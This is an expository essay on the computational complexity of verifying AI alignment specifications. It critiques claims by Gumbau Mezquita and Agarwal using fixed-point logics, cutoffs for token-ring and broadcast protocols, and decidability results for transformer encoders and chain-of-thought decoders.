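A digit flips when all the lower digits are 1, and counting stops when every digit is 1. On three elements, X goes from 000 through 001, 010 and so on to 111, which takes seven rounds. On 300 elements, it takes $2^{300}-1$ rounds. If a rule never reaches a fixed point, PFP treats the result as the empty relation.

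Vardi proved in 1982 that PFP expresses exactly the PSPACE properties on ordered finite structures. Bruse, Kronenberger and Lange sketch the proof in *Characterizing the Exponential-Space Hierarchy Via Partial Fixpoints* (2025). To evaluate a PFP formula, an algorithm stores the current version of the relation, computes the next one and counts the rounds, all in polynomial memory. Conversely, a relation can record the memory of any machine that uses polynomial memory, and a first-order formula can describe one step of the machine. This is the earlier circuit argument with a formula in place of the circuit. Numbering the memory cells requires the order.

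Gumbau Mezquita's summary of the field is mostly standard, but he equates NP with second-order logic, which quantifies over relations as well as individual elements. As Bruse and colleagues explain, only the existential part of this logic matches NP. The full logic matches the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems between NP and PSPACE.

### What clause 1 needs

In 1982, Vardi distinguished two ways to measure the difficulty of evaluating a formula on a structure. *Data complexity* measures how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the structure when the formula is fixed, and *expression complexity* measures how it grows with the length of the formula when the structure is fixed. In the table below, EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and EXPSPACE is the class solvable with exponential memory.

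| Logic | One formula, growing structures | One structure, growing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | Well inside P | PSPACE-complete |
| Least fixed-point logic | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Partial fixed-point logic | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

*The Fixpoint Bounded-Variable Queries are PSPACE-Complete* (Dziembowski, 1996) gives Vardi's results for first-order and fixed-point logic. *On the complexity of the model checking problem* (2012) notes that expression complexity is one exponential higher than data complexity for most of the logics Vardi studied.

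Gumbau Mezquita cites the theorem that PFP matches PSPACE, which is about data complexity. But clause 1 of Theorem 6 fixes a structure A and takes the worst case "over specifications expressible in PFP", so proving it requires a result about expression complexity instead.

Clause 1 is still true, for a simpler reason. A structure with two elements, 0 and 1, and a unary relation that is true only of 1 is enough to prove it, without PFP or self-modification. Every formula with "for all" and "there exists" over 0 and 1 can be written as a first-order sentence about this structure, so deciding which sentences are true there is PSPACE-hard. All the difficulty comes from the length of the formula. Pichler notes that first-order queries remain this hard even without negation.

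With unrestricted PFP specifications, the problem is harder than clause 1 states. A longer formula can iterate on a relation with more places, and a relation with k places on two elements has $2^k$ possible entries. The problem is then EXPSPACE-complete. Since P is known to be smaller than EXPSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P equals PSPACE.

Engineers are more likely to have one requirement and many machines, so data complexity is the relevant measure. It then matters whether the requirement needs PFP. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that general alignment specifications "inherently require PFP or higher", and a similar statement is an assumption of Theorem 6. He does not prove the claim or give an example of such a specification.

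One example partly supports him. If the elements of an ordered structure are the gates and memory bits of a circuit, a single PFP sentence can state that the circuit never reaches a bad state, and the same sentence works for every circuit. LFP could express this only if P equals PSPACE. If the elements are instead the circuit's states, LFP is enough, but the structure for a circuit with 300 memory bits may then have $2^{300}$ elements. How much logic a requirement needs therefore depends on how the structure represents the machine.

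The requirement also ranges over every circuit, but an AI developer can choose a design with a simpler safety argument. For the interpreter that has no command for wiping the disk, checking the list of commands is enough, and first-order logic can express that check. Gumbau Mezquita would have to show that no useful AI system has such a simple safety argument for the requirements that matter.

### Time, memory and chess

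According to Theorem 6, some specifications also have no "sub-exponential verification procedure", assuming that P differs from PSPACE. But this assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. It doesn't rule out one that takes $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, which is slower than any polynomial when n is large but much faster than $2^n$. For n = 300, that is about 160,000 steps.

Some PSPACE-complete problems have sub-exponential algorithms. For example, suppose we add meaningless symbols to each formula with "for all" and "there exists" over 0 and 1 until its length is squared. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, because adding the symbols takes only polynomial time. But trying all values of the variables now takes roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, where n is the new length. Ruling out sub-exponential algorithms for the original formulas requires a stronger assumption, such as the *exponential time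 hypothesis*, which is the assumption that one of the standard NP-complete problems takes exponential time.

For the PSPACE problem Gumbau Mezquita names, time may grow exponentially, but memory need not. He writes that monitoring one fixed environment demands "an impossible combinatorial explosion of memory", yet Savitch's method needs only 34 kilobytes for the 300-bit device. In practice, programs that store every state they visit do run out of memory, but they store those states to save time. Memory has to grow exponentially only in the EXPSPACE case, where the specifications themselves become longer and iterate on ever larger relations.

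He uses chess to illustrate intractability on a finite scale. Chess has about $10^{44}$ positions, few enough to number with 147 bits. He states that chess on N × N boards is PSPACE-complete and concludes that finding an efficient supervising algorithm is equivalent to settling whether P equals PSPACE. But Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win on an N × N board is EXPTIME-complete if games may go on indefinitely. P is known to be smaller than EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve that problem, whether or not P equals PSPACE. Chess is PSPACE-complete only if the rules end every game within a number of moves polynomial in N. Neither result applies directly to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, because it is a single finite case.

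### Sound, complete and tractable

A few months before Theorem 6 appeared, Agarwal (2026) argued in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier of AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Any two of these are possible. An exhaustive solver can be sound and complete on bounded networks, but may take exponential time. A verifier can also be fast and complete by passing every system, or fast and sound by passing none.

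Agarwal bases the trilemma on two barriers. The first is computational. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and for systems that can run any program, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what they compute. The second is a lack of information, since a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs and a system may misbehave on an untested one.

A simple classifier illustrates the lack of information. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they give the same output unless x lies between the two thresholds. If no test falls there, a verifier that relies on tests must treat them alike. To be sound, it must reject both, so it is not complete.

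Agarwal also derives a lower bound on how many aligned classifiers such a verifier must reject. Suppose it tests n inputs. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, and at least one of these has width 1/(n + 1) or more. Now place the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds in the middle of that interval. All classifiers with thresholds inside the interval give the same test results, so a sound verifier must reject them all. The aligned ones among them make up a range of thresholds of width at least

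$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}.$$

For nine tests, this is 0.05, and for 999 tests it is 0.0005.

This bound depends on placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its tests. In the original example, the boundary is known to be 0.05, and a single test at x = 0.05 is almost enough. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned, while an output of 0 means that the classifier is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. A verifier that can read θ needs no tests. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof about missing information applies only to procedures that learn about the system through tests.

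A verifier that reads a network's weights can reason about infinitely many inputs at once. Agarwal's own experiment does this for a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 on a square of inputs. The verifier computes guaranteed lower bounds on the output over parts of the square. It certifies regions covering up to 49% of the square but is inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more.

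This shows only the limits of one fast method, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. The 32 neurons divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each, so a program could check them all exactly in well under a second. The network had only 95% accuracy after training, so it may also violate the requirement somewhere in the square, in which case a sound verifier should not certify the whole square.

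The trilemma requires only the computational barrier. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time verifier is both sound and complete for all ReLU networks with linear conditions. Agarwal claims that the lack of information would remain an obstacle even if P equalled NP. That is true for a verifier that can only run tests, but if P equalled NP, a verifier with access to the weights could decide every such case in polynomial time.

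Corollary 3 in Gumbau Mezquita's paper derives the same trilemma from Theorem 6. A sound and complete verifier correctly decides whether any given system meets its specification on all finite structures, and a tractable one does so in polynomial time. According to the proof, a verifier with all three properties would contradict clause 1 if P differs from PSPACE, and clause 2 in any case.

The contradiction with clause 1 needs one more step, because that clause concerns a single structure and the supposed verifier checks specifications across all of them. A first-order sentence can completely describe any one finite structure, so a specification can take the form "if the structure is this one, then the requirement holds".

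Soundness and completeness already conflict in the all-sizes problem, so tractability matters only for the fixed-size problem. A sound and complete verifier exists for that problem. For devices described by circuits, Savitch's method is one such verifier. If P ≠ PSPACE, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time. This assumption is weaker than Agarwal's assumption that P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE.

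Neither trilemma rules out a fast, sound and complete verifier for a narrower class of systems, even if those systems have enormous numbers of states. For example, suppose a device consists of unconnected 10-bit parts, and its state is bad if any part is in a bad state. A device with 30 parts has $2^{300}$ joint states, but a verifier can check each part separately and examine at most 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 states.

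## Rings and networks of identical processes

A verifier can check 30 unconnected parts one at a time, but in most systems the parts communicate. Designers often leave the number of parts open. For example, a protocol that keeps the memory caches of processor cores consistent should work for any number of cores. These systems, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, are the closest classical counterpart to a single AI design that runs on any number of machines.

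In the basic model, a *process* is a program with finitely many states, and every node of a network runs a copy of the same process. The *parameterised model checking problem* is to decide, given a process P and a property φ, whether φ holds on every network in a stated family, such as all rings. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, write $P^G$ for the network G with a copy of P at every node. The answer is yes if

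$$P^G\models\varphi\quad\text{for every } G\in\mathbf{G},$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is the family. This is the all-sizes problem with the number of units as the size, and the fixed-size problem for each network is still decidable.

### A ring that computes

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the parameterised problem is undecidable, even though every process has finitely many states. Given any Turing machine M, one can build a family of finite systems in which the nth system simulates M within limits set by n and signals an error if M halts. All the systems are free of errors exactly when M never halts. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder (2024) write in *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* that the proof relies crucially on the processes having identities and on their communication having a structure. For example, process 7 may be able to send a message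 specifically to process 8.

In 1988 Ichiro Suzuki showed that a ring of n identical processes can simulate a Turing machine with n tape cells. The processes communicate only through a token that travels round the ring in one direction and carries one of two values.

One way to simulate a Turing machine on the ring is for each process to store the symbol in one tape cell. One process also stores the machine's state and records that the head is at its cell. The process that has the token at the start marks its cell as the first. To move the head right, its process sends the machine's state to the next process. Moving left is harder because the token never travels left. Instead, the head stays where it is and every process sends its symbol to the next process. This shifts the whole tape one place to the right, so the head is now over the cell that was on its left. If a symbol takes several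 bits, the processes can send it one bit per lap of the token.

If the machine halts, the process holding the head enters an error state. If the head runs off the last cell, the simulation stops without an error. As in the earlier reduction from the halting problem, some ring reaches the error if and only if the machine halts. Deciding whether rings of every size are safe is therefore co-RE-complete.

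The circuit that made reachability PSPACE-hard for a single device has nearly the same design as these rings, with one small block copied for each memory cell. Deciding whether the device is safe is PSPACE-complete if the input lists the copies. It is co-RE-complete if the device must be safe for every number of copies, and for these rings the same construction gives both hardness results.

### A token that carries no value

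E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that the problem becomes decidable if the token carries no value. A process can still change its own state and keep the token for any finite time before passing it on. The properties may use "always" and "eventually" but not "at the next step", so they cannot specify an exact number of steps.

Their proof uses a *cutoff*, a number c such that if systems of up to c units are correct, then systems with any number of units are correct. An algorithm given the cutoff can check the systems up to that size and stop. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) lists the cutoffs for four forms of property. In the examples below, the processes share a printer.

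| The property concerns | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each process | Every process that requests the printer eventually gets it | 2 |
| Each process and the next one | A process and the next one never print at the same time | 3 |
| Any two processes | No two processes ever print at the same time | 4 |
| Each process, the next one and any third | After a process passes on the token, the next one gets it before any third | 5 |

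Suppose each process has three states: idle, ready and printing. An idle process becomes ready when it receives the token, then prints, then passes the token on and becomes idle. In a ring of n processes, any of the n processes can hold the token, and the holder is either ready or printing, so the ring has 2n reachable states. Rings of two, three and four processes have 4, 6 and 8 states, or 18 in total. No two processes are printing in any of these states, and a ring of one process has no second process to print at the same time. Since the cutoff is 4, no two processes ever print at the same time in a ring of any size.

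To see why four is enough, suppose a faulty version of the process can keep printing after it passes on the token. In a ring of 100, process 17 prints, passes the token on and keeps printing. The token eventually reaches process 60, which also starts to print. The other 98 processes form two stretches, one from 18 to 59 and the other from 61 round to 16. Each stretch affects processes 17 and 60 only by taking in the token and later passing it on. A single process does the same, so we can replace each stretch with one process and get a ring of four with the same fault. The token may spend less time between the two printing processes, but the property cannot refer to the number of steps.

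The same argument explains the other cutoffs. A property of one process needs two processes, that one and another to stand for the rest of the ring. A property of a process and the next one needs three, because there is no stretch between them and one more process can stand for the rest. If the property also concerns a third process anywhere else in the ring, the three are separated by at most two stretches, so five processes are enough. Aminof and colleagues prove that, for properties of any k processes, a cutoff of 2k is enough for rings and k + 1 is enough for networks in which every process can pass the token to every other.

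The replacement fails when the token has two values, because a stretch of 42 processes can store 42 bits and change the token's value depending on those bits. One small process cannot reproduce that behavior.

The cutoff depends on the form of the property, not on how complicated the process is. Aminof and colleagues show that it stays the same even if each process has infinitely many states, although checking the small rings may then be undecidable. Properties that mix "for all" and "there exists" can need larger cutoffs. One example is the property that there are two processes such that every remaining process is next to one of them. A ring of six has this property, because two processes on opposite sides satisfy it, but a ring of seven does not. So 2 × 3 = 6 is not a cutoff for this property of three processes, although an earlier paper had stated that it would be.

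The design cannot be automated in general, even though the check is decidable. Jacobs and Bloem prove that no algorithm can decide, for every specification of this kind, whether some process satisfies it on all rings. The problem is already undecidable for a ring of two processes. The halting problem reduces to it, because a specification can require a process to write out a complete halting run of a given Turing machine.

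### Where cutoffs fail

A token without a value can still carry information if the processes can choose its direction. Aminof and colleagues consider rings in which a process can send the token either way and can refuse it from one side. It is then undecidable whether any process ever enters a given bad state.

The proof simulates a *two-counter machine*, which stores two whole numbers and can add one to a number, subtract one or test whether it is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation. The process that starts with the token acts as the controller, and each of the other n − 1 processes stores one bit for each counter. A counter's value is the number of its bits that are 1. There are six commands, numbered 0 to 5, and every process stores the number of the current one. Each time the controller sends the token clockwise round the ring, this number goes up by one, returning to 0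 after 5. To carry out the current command, the controller sends the token anticlockwise.

Suppose the command is to add one to the first counter. A process whose bit for that counter is already 1 passes the token on. The first process whose bit is 0 changes it to 1 and sends the token back. If the token returns to the controller from the side it left, the command has succeeded. If it arrives from the other side, every bit was already 1 and the ring is too small to continue. The test for zero works similarly. As with Suzuki's rings, if the two-counter machine halts, some ring is large enough for its whole run.

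The shape of the network can also make verification undecidable, even when the processes cannot choose a direction. In any family of networks, properties of single runs that concern a fixed number of processes have a cutoff. But Aminof and colleagues construct artificial families for which no algorithm can compute the cutoff from that number, so verification is undecidable when the property may concern any number of processes.

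Some properties instead concern which futures remain possible, such as "the token can still reach process i without first visiting process j". Edmund Clarke and colleagues showed in 2004 that, for a certain process and family of networks, no single cutoff works for all these properties, because for every c, one of them holds on the networks with at most c nodes and fails on all larger ones. Aminof and colleagues obtain a cutoff by limiting how deeply such statements can be nested.

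A cutoff always exists for a single system and a single safety property, as Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) note in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*. If the system is safe at every size, 1 is a cutoff. Otherwise, the smallest unsafe size is a cutoff. The Goldbach program has a cutoff in the same sense, but nobody knows its value. A cutoff is useful only if it is known and small enough to check.

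### How large cutoffs can become

Jaber and colleagues give an example in which a small process needs a large cutoff. On the first step, one process enters a cycle of three states and the others enter a cycle of five. On each later step, one process in the larger cycle triggers the step and drops out for good, while every other remaining process moves one place along its cycle. The error occurs when the process in the smaller cycle and those in the larger cycle are all in the last state of their cycles.

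The process in the small cycle is in its last state after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 steps. Those in the large cycle are in theirs after 4, 9 and 14 steps, so the first match comes after 14. Each step needs a different process to trigger it, as do the first move and the final move into the error state, so the error requires at least 16 processes. Testing every size up to 15 would therefore reveal no error. For cycles of lengths p and q with no common factor, the required number is pq + 1, which grows quadratically with the size of the process.

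Much larger cutoffs are possible in *broadcast protocols*, in which one process sends a message and all the others react. As the number of states in the process grows, the necessary cutoff can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. An algorithm can still decide safety for all sizes. The processes have no identities, so only the number in each state matters. If a group of processes can reach an error, so can any group with at least as many in each state. The algorithm can therefore work backwards from the error and list only the smallest groups that can reach it. This list always stops growing after finitely many steps, though completing it may take an enormous amount of time.

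A simple restriction can remove nearly all of this difficulty. Guillou and colleagues study broadcast protocols in which no state allows a process both to send and to receive. This restriction suits suspended Java threads, which do nothing until another thread wakes them. Under it, deciding whether any process can reach a given state, for any number of processes, is P-complete, so it takes only polynomial time.

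Jaber and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee small cutoffs. They tested these conditions on seven models of distributed applications, including a lock service and a landing protocol for small aircraft. The cutoffs were between 2 and 5, and verification took at most 17.1 seconds. Without the cutoffs, checking more than nine processes exceeded the 30-minute limit for every model.

### When an open number makes the problem easier

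Some systems are easier to check for every number of processes at once than for one given number. *Model Checking Parameterized Asynchronous Shared-Memory Systems* (Durand-Gasselin, Esparza and colleagues, 2015) studies systems with a *leader* process and any number of identical *contributors*. The processes communicate through one shared register, which holds one of finitely many values. A process can read the register or write to it, but cannot lock it, so other processes may write between its read and its next write.

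One example of a *liveness* property of the leader is "every request eventually gets an answer". With finite-state processes, deciding whether some run violates such a property is PSPACE-complete for a given number of processes but NP-complete when any number is allowed.

*Pushdown machines* have a finite set of states and an unlimited stack, and they model programs with recursion. Because the stack is unlimited, even a single pushdown machine is not a finite configuration in the sense used so far. With two such machines, the problem is undecidable, because one stack can hold the part of a Turing machine's tape to the left of the head and the other can hold the rest. With any number of contributors, the problem is decidable, and *On parametrized verification of asynchronous, shared-memory pushdown systems* (2016) shows that it is PSPACE-complete.

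| System and property | Given number of processes | Every number of processes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with a two-valued token, safety | PSPACE-complete | co-RE-complete |
| Anonymous processes that communicate in pairs, with a leader, safety | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Leader and contributors with a shared register, liveness | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| The same with pushdown machines, liveness | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

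The two columns also differ in which programs the processes can run. When the number of processes is given, the input lists every machine separately, so the machines can have different programs and play different parts in a computation. When the number is left open, all the contributors run the same program.

Leaving the number of contributors open makes verification easier because contributors can copy one another. Suppose one contributor reads a 1 from the register and then writes a 2. Another can read the same 1 but wait to write its 2 until much later, when the leader has moved on. With enough contributors, any value that one of them can write can be written again at any later time. To look for a safety violation, a verifier can therefore track the set of values the contributors can write instead of tracking each contributor. This set only grows, so if the register has ten possible values,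 the set can grow at most ten times. Durand-Gasselin and colleagues needed a different proof for liveness, because a finite number of waiting contributors cannot supply late writes forever.

Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, describe the advantage of leaving the number of participants open. A search for a bad run can then add participants as needed, whereas with a fixed number it may run out of them.

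Late writes also explain how an undecidable problem can become decidable when the number of contributors is not fixed. A leader and a single contributor, both pushdown machines, can simulate a Turing machine if they take turns using the register. With more contributors, late writes can disrupt the simulation and cause errors that the Turing machine would never produce. If the system is safe for every number of contributors, it is safe with one, but if it is unsafe for some number, it may or may not be safe with one. An algorithm that checks whether the system is safe for every number therefore doesn't have to solve the undecidable case of one contributor.

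These results depend on which actions the property covers. If it also covers the contributors' actions, it can apply only to runs in which each read and the write that follows it happen without interruption. This has the same effect as a lock and prevents late writes. According to Durand-Gasselin and colleagues, when the number of contributors is not fixed, the problem is then EXPSPACE-complete for finite-state processes and undecidable for pushdown machines.

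### Whether every infinite family is equally hard

In Section 6.1 of his paper, Gumbau Mezquita writes that a certificate for a fixed finite domain "does not generalise", and that checking a parameterised family of finite domains at every size "is equivalent to quantification over all finite structures". His Theorem 5, which states that no infallible, complete and tractable verifier exists, relies on both claims.

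In rings whose processes pass a token that carries no value, checking rings with up to four processes is enough to prove that no two processes print at the same time in a ring of any size. The parameterised problem for properties of this kind is decidable, even though the family of rings is infinite. Verifying an infinite family is therefore not always equivalent to finite validity, which is undecidable by Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

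If an algorithm can list the members of a family and check each one, the all-sizes problem is in co-RE and therefore reduces to finite validity, which is co-RE-complete. For the two problems to be equivalent, finite validity must also reduce to the all-sizes problem. Suzuki's construction provides such a reduction for rings with a two-valued token, but none exists for rings with a valueless token.

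If a "parameterised family" must contain every finite structure of each size, the claim is true by definition, because such a family is the class of all finite structures. But the claim then does not apply to a family of machines built to one plan, such as rings of different sizes.

Even if the units of an AI system exchange much richer messages than a valueless token, that alone does not make the problem undecidable. Processes in a broadcast protocol can choose between different messages, but safety is decidable for any number of them because they have no identities or fixed positions. In Suzuki's rings, each process has a fixed neighbour and the token carries a value, so the processes can act as the cells of a tape. The difference between the two cases resembles the boundary between unary and binary relations in Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

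Computers in a data centre have addresses and can send one another any message, so the safety problem for arbitrary programs on clusters of every size is co-RE-complete. An infinite range of sizes is not enough to establish the same result for a narrower class of AI systems, because the result also depends on how their units communicate.

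## Transformers with unbounded inputs, bounded inputs and fixed-width numbers

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. The length of a transformer's input and the number of bits in each number it uses can both vary, though both are finite on any actual machine. Whether an algorithm can decide if a transformer is safe at every size depends on which of these two may grow, and on whether the transformer can write notes and read them later.

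### What an encoder computes

A transformer receives a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds a code for the token's position. A fixed number of layers then update the vectors. In each layer, an *attention head* computes a score for every pair of positions. Each position then receives an average of the vectors at all positions, weighted toward those with higher scores. A small ReLU network then processes each position separately. Ordinary transformers turn scores into weights with the function *softmax*. Theorists often replace it with *hardmax*, which gives equal weight to the positions with the highest score and none to the rest.

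An *encoder* computes a yes-or-no answer from the last vector, which suits tasks such as filtering spam. A *decoder* computes a new token, adds it to the input and repeats the process. GPT, Claude and Gemini are decoders, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

The *satisfiability problem* for encoders is to decide whether any input makes a given encoder answer yes. Suppose a spam filter must never let through a message that contains every phrase on some list. One can build an encoder that answers yes exactly when a message contains all the phrases and the filter lets it through. The filter is safe if and only if this encoder is not satisfiable. Trying inputs in order of length eventually reveals any violation, so the safety problem is in co-RE.

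### How attention checks a tiling

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that the satisfiability problem is undecidable if inputs can have any length and the arithmetic is exact. They reduced a tiling problem to it. An instance of the tiling problem consists of a finite set of tiles, a list of pairs that may stand side by side and a list of pairs that may stand one above the other. The goal is to decide whether these tiles can fill some triangle (one tile in the top row, two in the next and so on) whose first and last tiles are given.

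This is undecidable because the rows can record successive moments in a Turing machine's run, like the grid in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. A triangle is large enough because the head moves at most one cell per step. The two-step run described there becomes a triangle of six tiles, which the encoder receives row by row:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
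| Tile | 0, head in A | 1 | 0, head in B | 1, head in Stop | 1 | 0 |

(In the full proof, each tile records three neighbouring cells, so that comparing pairs of tiles is enough to check the machine's rules.)

Tiles that stand side by side are next to each other in the input, but the distance between a tile and the one below it grows from row to row. If a tile is at position i in row r, the tile below it is at position i + r. The encoder checks the triangle in four layers:

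1. The position code for i includes the triangular number i(i + 1)/2. The row of position i is the number of triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, ...) that are at most i. A head gives the top score to every position whose triangular number is at most i, and averages a component that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. The result is 1/r.
2. Another head picks out the position j for which j × 1/r = 1, which gives r itself.
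3. Three heads fetch the tiles at positions i − 1, i + 1 and i + r. For the last of these, the score −|i + r − j| is highest at j = i + r. A ReLU network compares the tiles with the lists and outputs 0 if they match, and a positive number if they do not.
4. A final head averages these outputs over the whole input. The encoder answers yes only if the average is 0.

For position 4, three triangular numbers (0, 1 and 3) are at most 4, so r = 3 and the tile below is at position 7. The encoder checks a record of the Turing machine's run supplied in the input, rather than running the machine itself. Some input passes this check if and only if the machine halts, so deciding safety for inputs of every length is co-RE-complete.

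The problem remains undecidable without exact arithmetic, even if the number of bits used for each number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For an input of n tokens, the largest numbers in the proof are around $n^2$ and the fractions need a precision of about 1/n, so this many bits is enough. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use about four more bits each time the length doubles, or about 80 bits for a million tokens and 160 for a trillion.

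They left open whether hardmax was essential. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it is not. Their encoders use softmax and have two attention layers and no position codes, so token order makes no difference. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm decides this for every equation.

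Averaging can check such an equation by comparing shares of tokens. For xy = z, the numbers of tokens a, b and c in the input represent x, y and z. An input with two a's, three b's, six c's and an end marker has 12 tokens. A first average gives the share of a's, 2/12. The encoder keeps this value at the positions that hold a b and sets it to 0 elsewhere, so a second average gives (3 × 2/12)/12 = 6/144. The share of c's times the share of end markers is also 6/144, so the equation holds. With enough token types, an encoder can check any polynomial equation this way, and it accepts some input exactly when the equation has a solution.

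Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also trained softmax encoders to decide whether the number of b's is at most the kth power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The encoders were at least 99% accurate on inputs of up to 500 tokens, the lengths used in training, and at least 94% accurate on inputs of 501 to 1,000 tokens. Training can therefore produce encoders that approximate this counting, but the undecidability proof relies on encoders that count exactly at every length.

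### Limiting the length of the input

If inputs have at most n tokens, an algorithm can try them all, however precise the arithmetic is. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the complexity of deciding whether a violation exists depends on whether n is written in unary or binary. In unary, a bound of n takes n strokes to write, and the problem is NP-complete. As with feedforward networks, the certificate is the input that causes the violation. In binary, a bound of one million takes only 20 digits, so the certificate can be exponentially longer than the problem statement, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

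The unary version is in NP, so it is not PSPACE-hard unless NP equals PSPACE. Gumbau Mezquita's division into a PSPACE-hard problem for one size and a co-RE-complete problem for all sizes therefore does not fit encoders with a unary length limit. The binary version is PSPACE-hard, but it is not in PSPACE unless PSPACE equals NEXPTIME. The difficulty lies in finding the right input, because an encoder makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers and leaves no long run for a verifier to follow.

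### Limiting the number of bits

Suppose instead that inputs can have any length but every number has b bits. The tiling check then fails on long inputs because position numbers start again from zero or stay at the largest value the format allows, and fractions such as 1/r round to the same value for many different rows.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability becomes decidable, first for position codes that repeat every p tokens. Take a long input that the encoder accepts, and go through it in blocks of p tokens. After each block, record the running totals from which the attention heads compute their averages. These totals have a fixed number of bits, so they can take only finitely many values, and in a long enough input the same totals occur twice. Deleting the blocks between the two points leaves the final totals unchanged, and so the encoder still accepts. (The proof keeps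 a copy of every kind of block, so that no vector disappears altogether.)

Repeating this shortens the input until its length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder. This length is a cutoff like those for token rings, but on input length instead of the number of processes. It puts satisfiability in NEXPTIME, because an accepted input within the cutoff is a certificate. But the cutoff is far too large for a search. The bound in the proof is $2^{|T|^6}$ blocks, where |T| is the sum of the numbers of token types, layers, heads, vector components, bits and positions in a period. For a tiny encoder with |T| = 100, that is $2^{10^{12}}$ blocks.

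The same idea gives a better bound on memory if the hardware adds the numbers in order. An algorithm can guess the final averages, then guess the input one token at a time while storing only the running totals, and check at the end that the totals match the guessed averages. This needs only polynomial memory, so the periodic case is also in PSPACE. If the position codes need not repeat within a short period, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

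The limit on bits has to apply inside the attention heads as well. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) studies transformers that use a constant number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where the number grows with the logarithm of the input length. Two layers are then enough to make satisfiability undecidable. There is also no computable bound on how long test inputs must be to distinguish any two such transformers of a given size that behave differently. If the number of bits is constant inside attention too, an exponential length is enough, and sometimes necessary. For example, a one-layer transformer with p-bit numbers can accept exactly the inputs that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the token a. At p = 16, no test with fewer than 65,536 tokens would distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything.

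Even longer inputs may be necessary when the heads can use the order of tokens more effectively. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) consider heads that each select a single position and can ignore everything after the current one. They again use tilings, but label each tile with its column number in n binary digits. A head can then find the tile directly above by selecting the most recent tile with the same column number. The encoder needs no large position numbers and can check any number of rows of $2^n$ tiles. This is enough to check a run of a Turing machine with $2^n$ cells of memory, and satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete.

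For some encoders whose size is polynomial in n, the shortest accepted input has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens. For n = 7, that is more than $10^{38}$. An algorithm can still decide whether a given encoder accepts any input, because each encoder compares a fixed number of digits and so cannot check wider rows. These results hold for fixed-width numbers as long as the machine always adds them in the same order, which real chips may not do. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether softmax transformers with fixed-width numbers can be equally compact.

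*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) contrasts ordinary neural networks, for which verification is NP-complete, with transformers, for which it is undecidable. This contrast holds when both the input and the precision are unbounded. For the encoders above, bounding either one makes verification decidable.

### Decoders that write notes

Fixing the number of bits has a different effect on a decoder that generates intermediate tokens before answering, as current language models usually do. These tokens are called a *chain of thought*. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the decoder can use the text as memory.

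*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that a decoder can simulate a Turing machine by using its *context window* as memory. The decoder computes each token from the last s tokens, which make up the window. When a new token enters, the oldest drops out, so the window works as a queue and can store the Turing machine's tape. Each token holds one tape symbol and the current state of a simple machine that reads from the front of the queue and writes at the back. A single attention head takes the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest, and a ReLU network applies the machine's rule to produce the next token. To simulate t steps of a Turing machine that uses s cells, the decoder generates about t × s tokens.

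The weights and the number of bits stay the same for every s. Only the position code changes, because it has to mark the oldest token in the window. Li and Wang conclude that a decoder with a window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n), where n is the length of the input. If the window is polynomial in n, these problems make up PSPACE.

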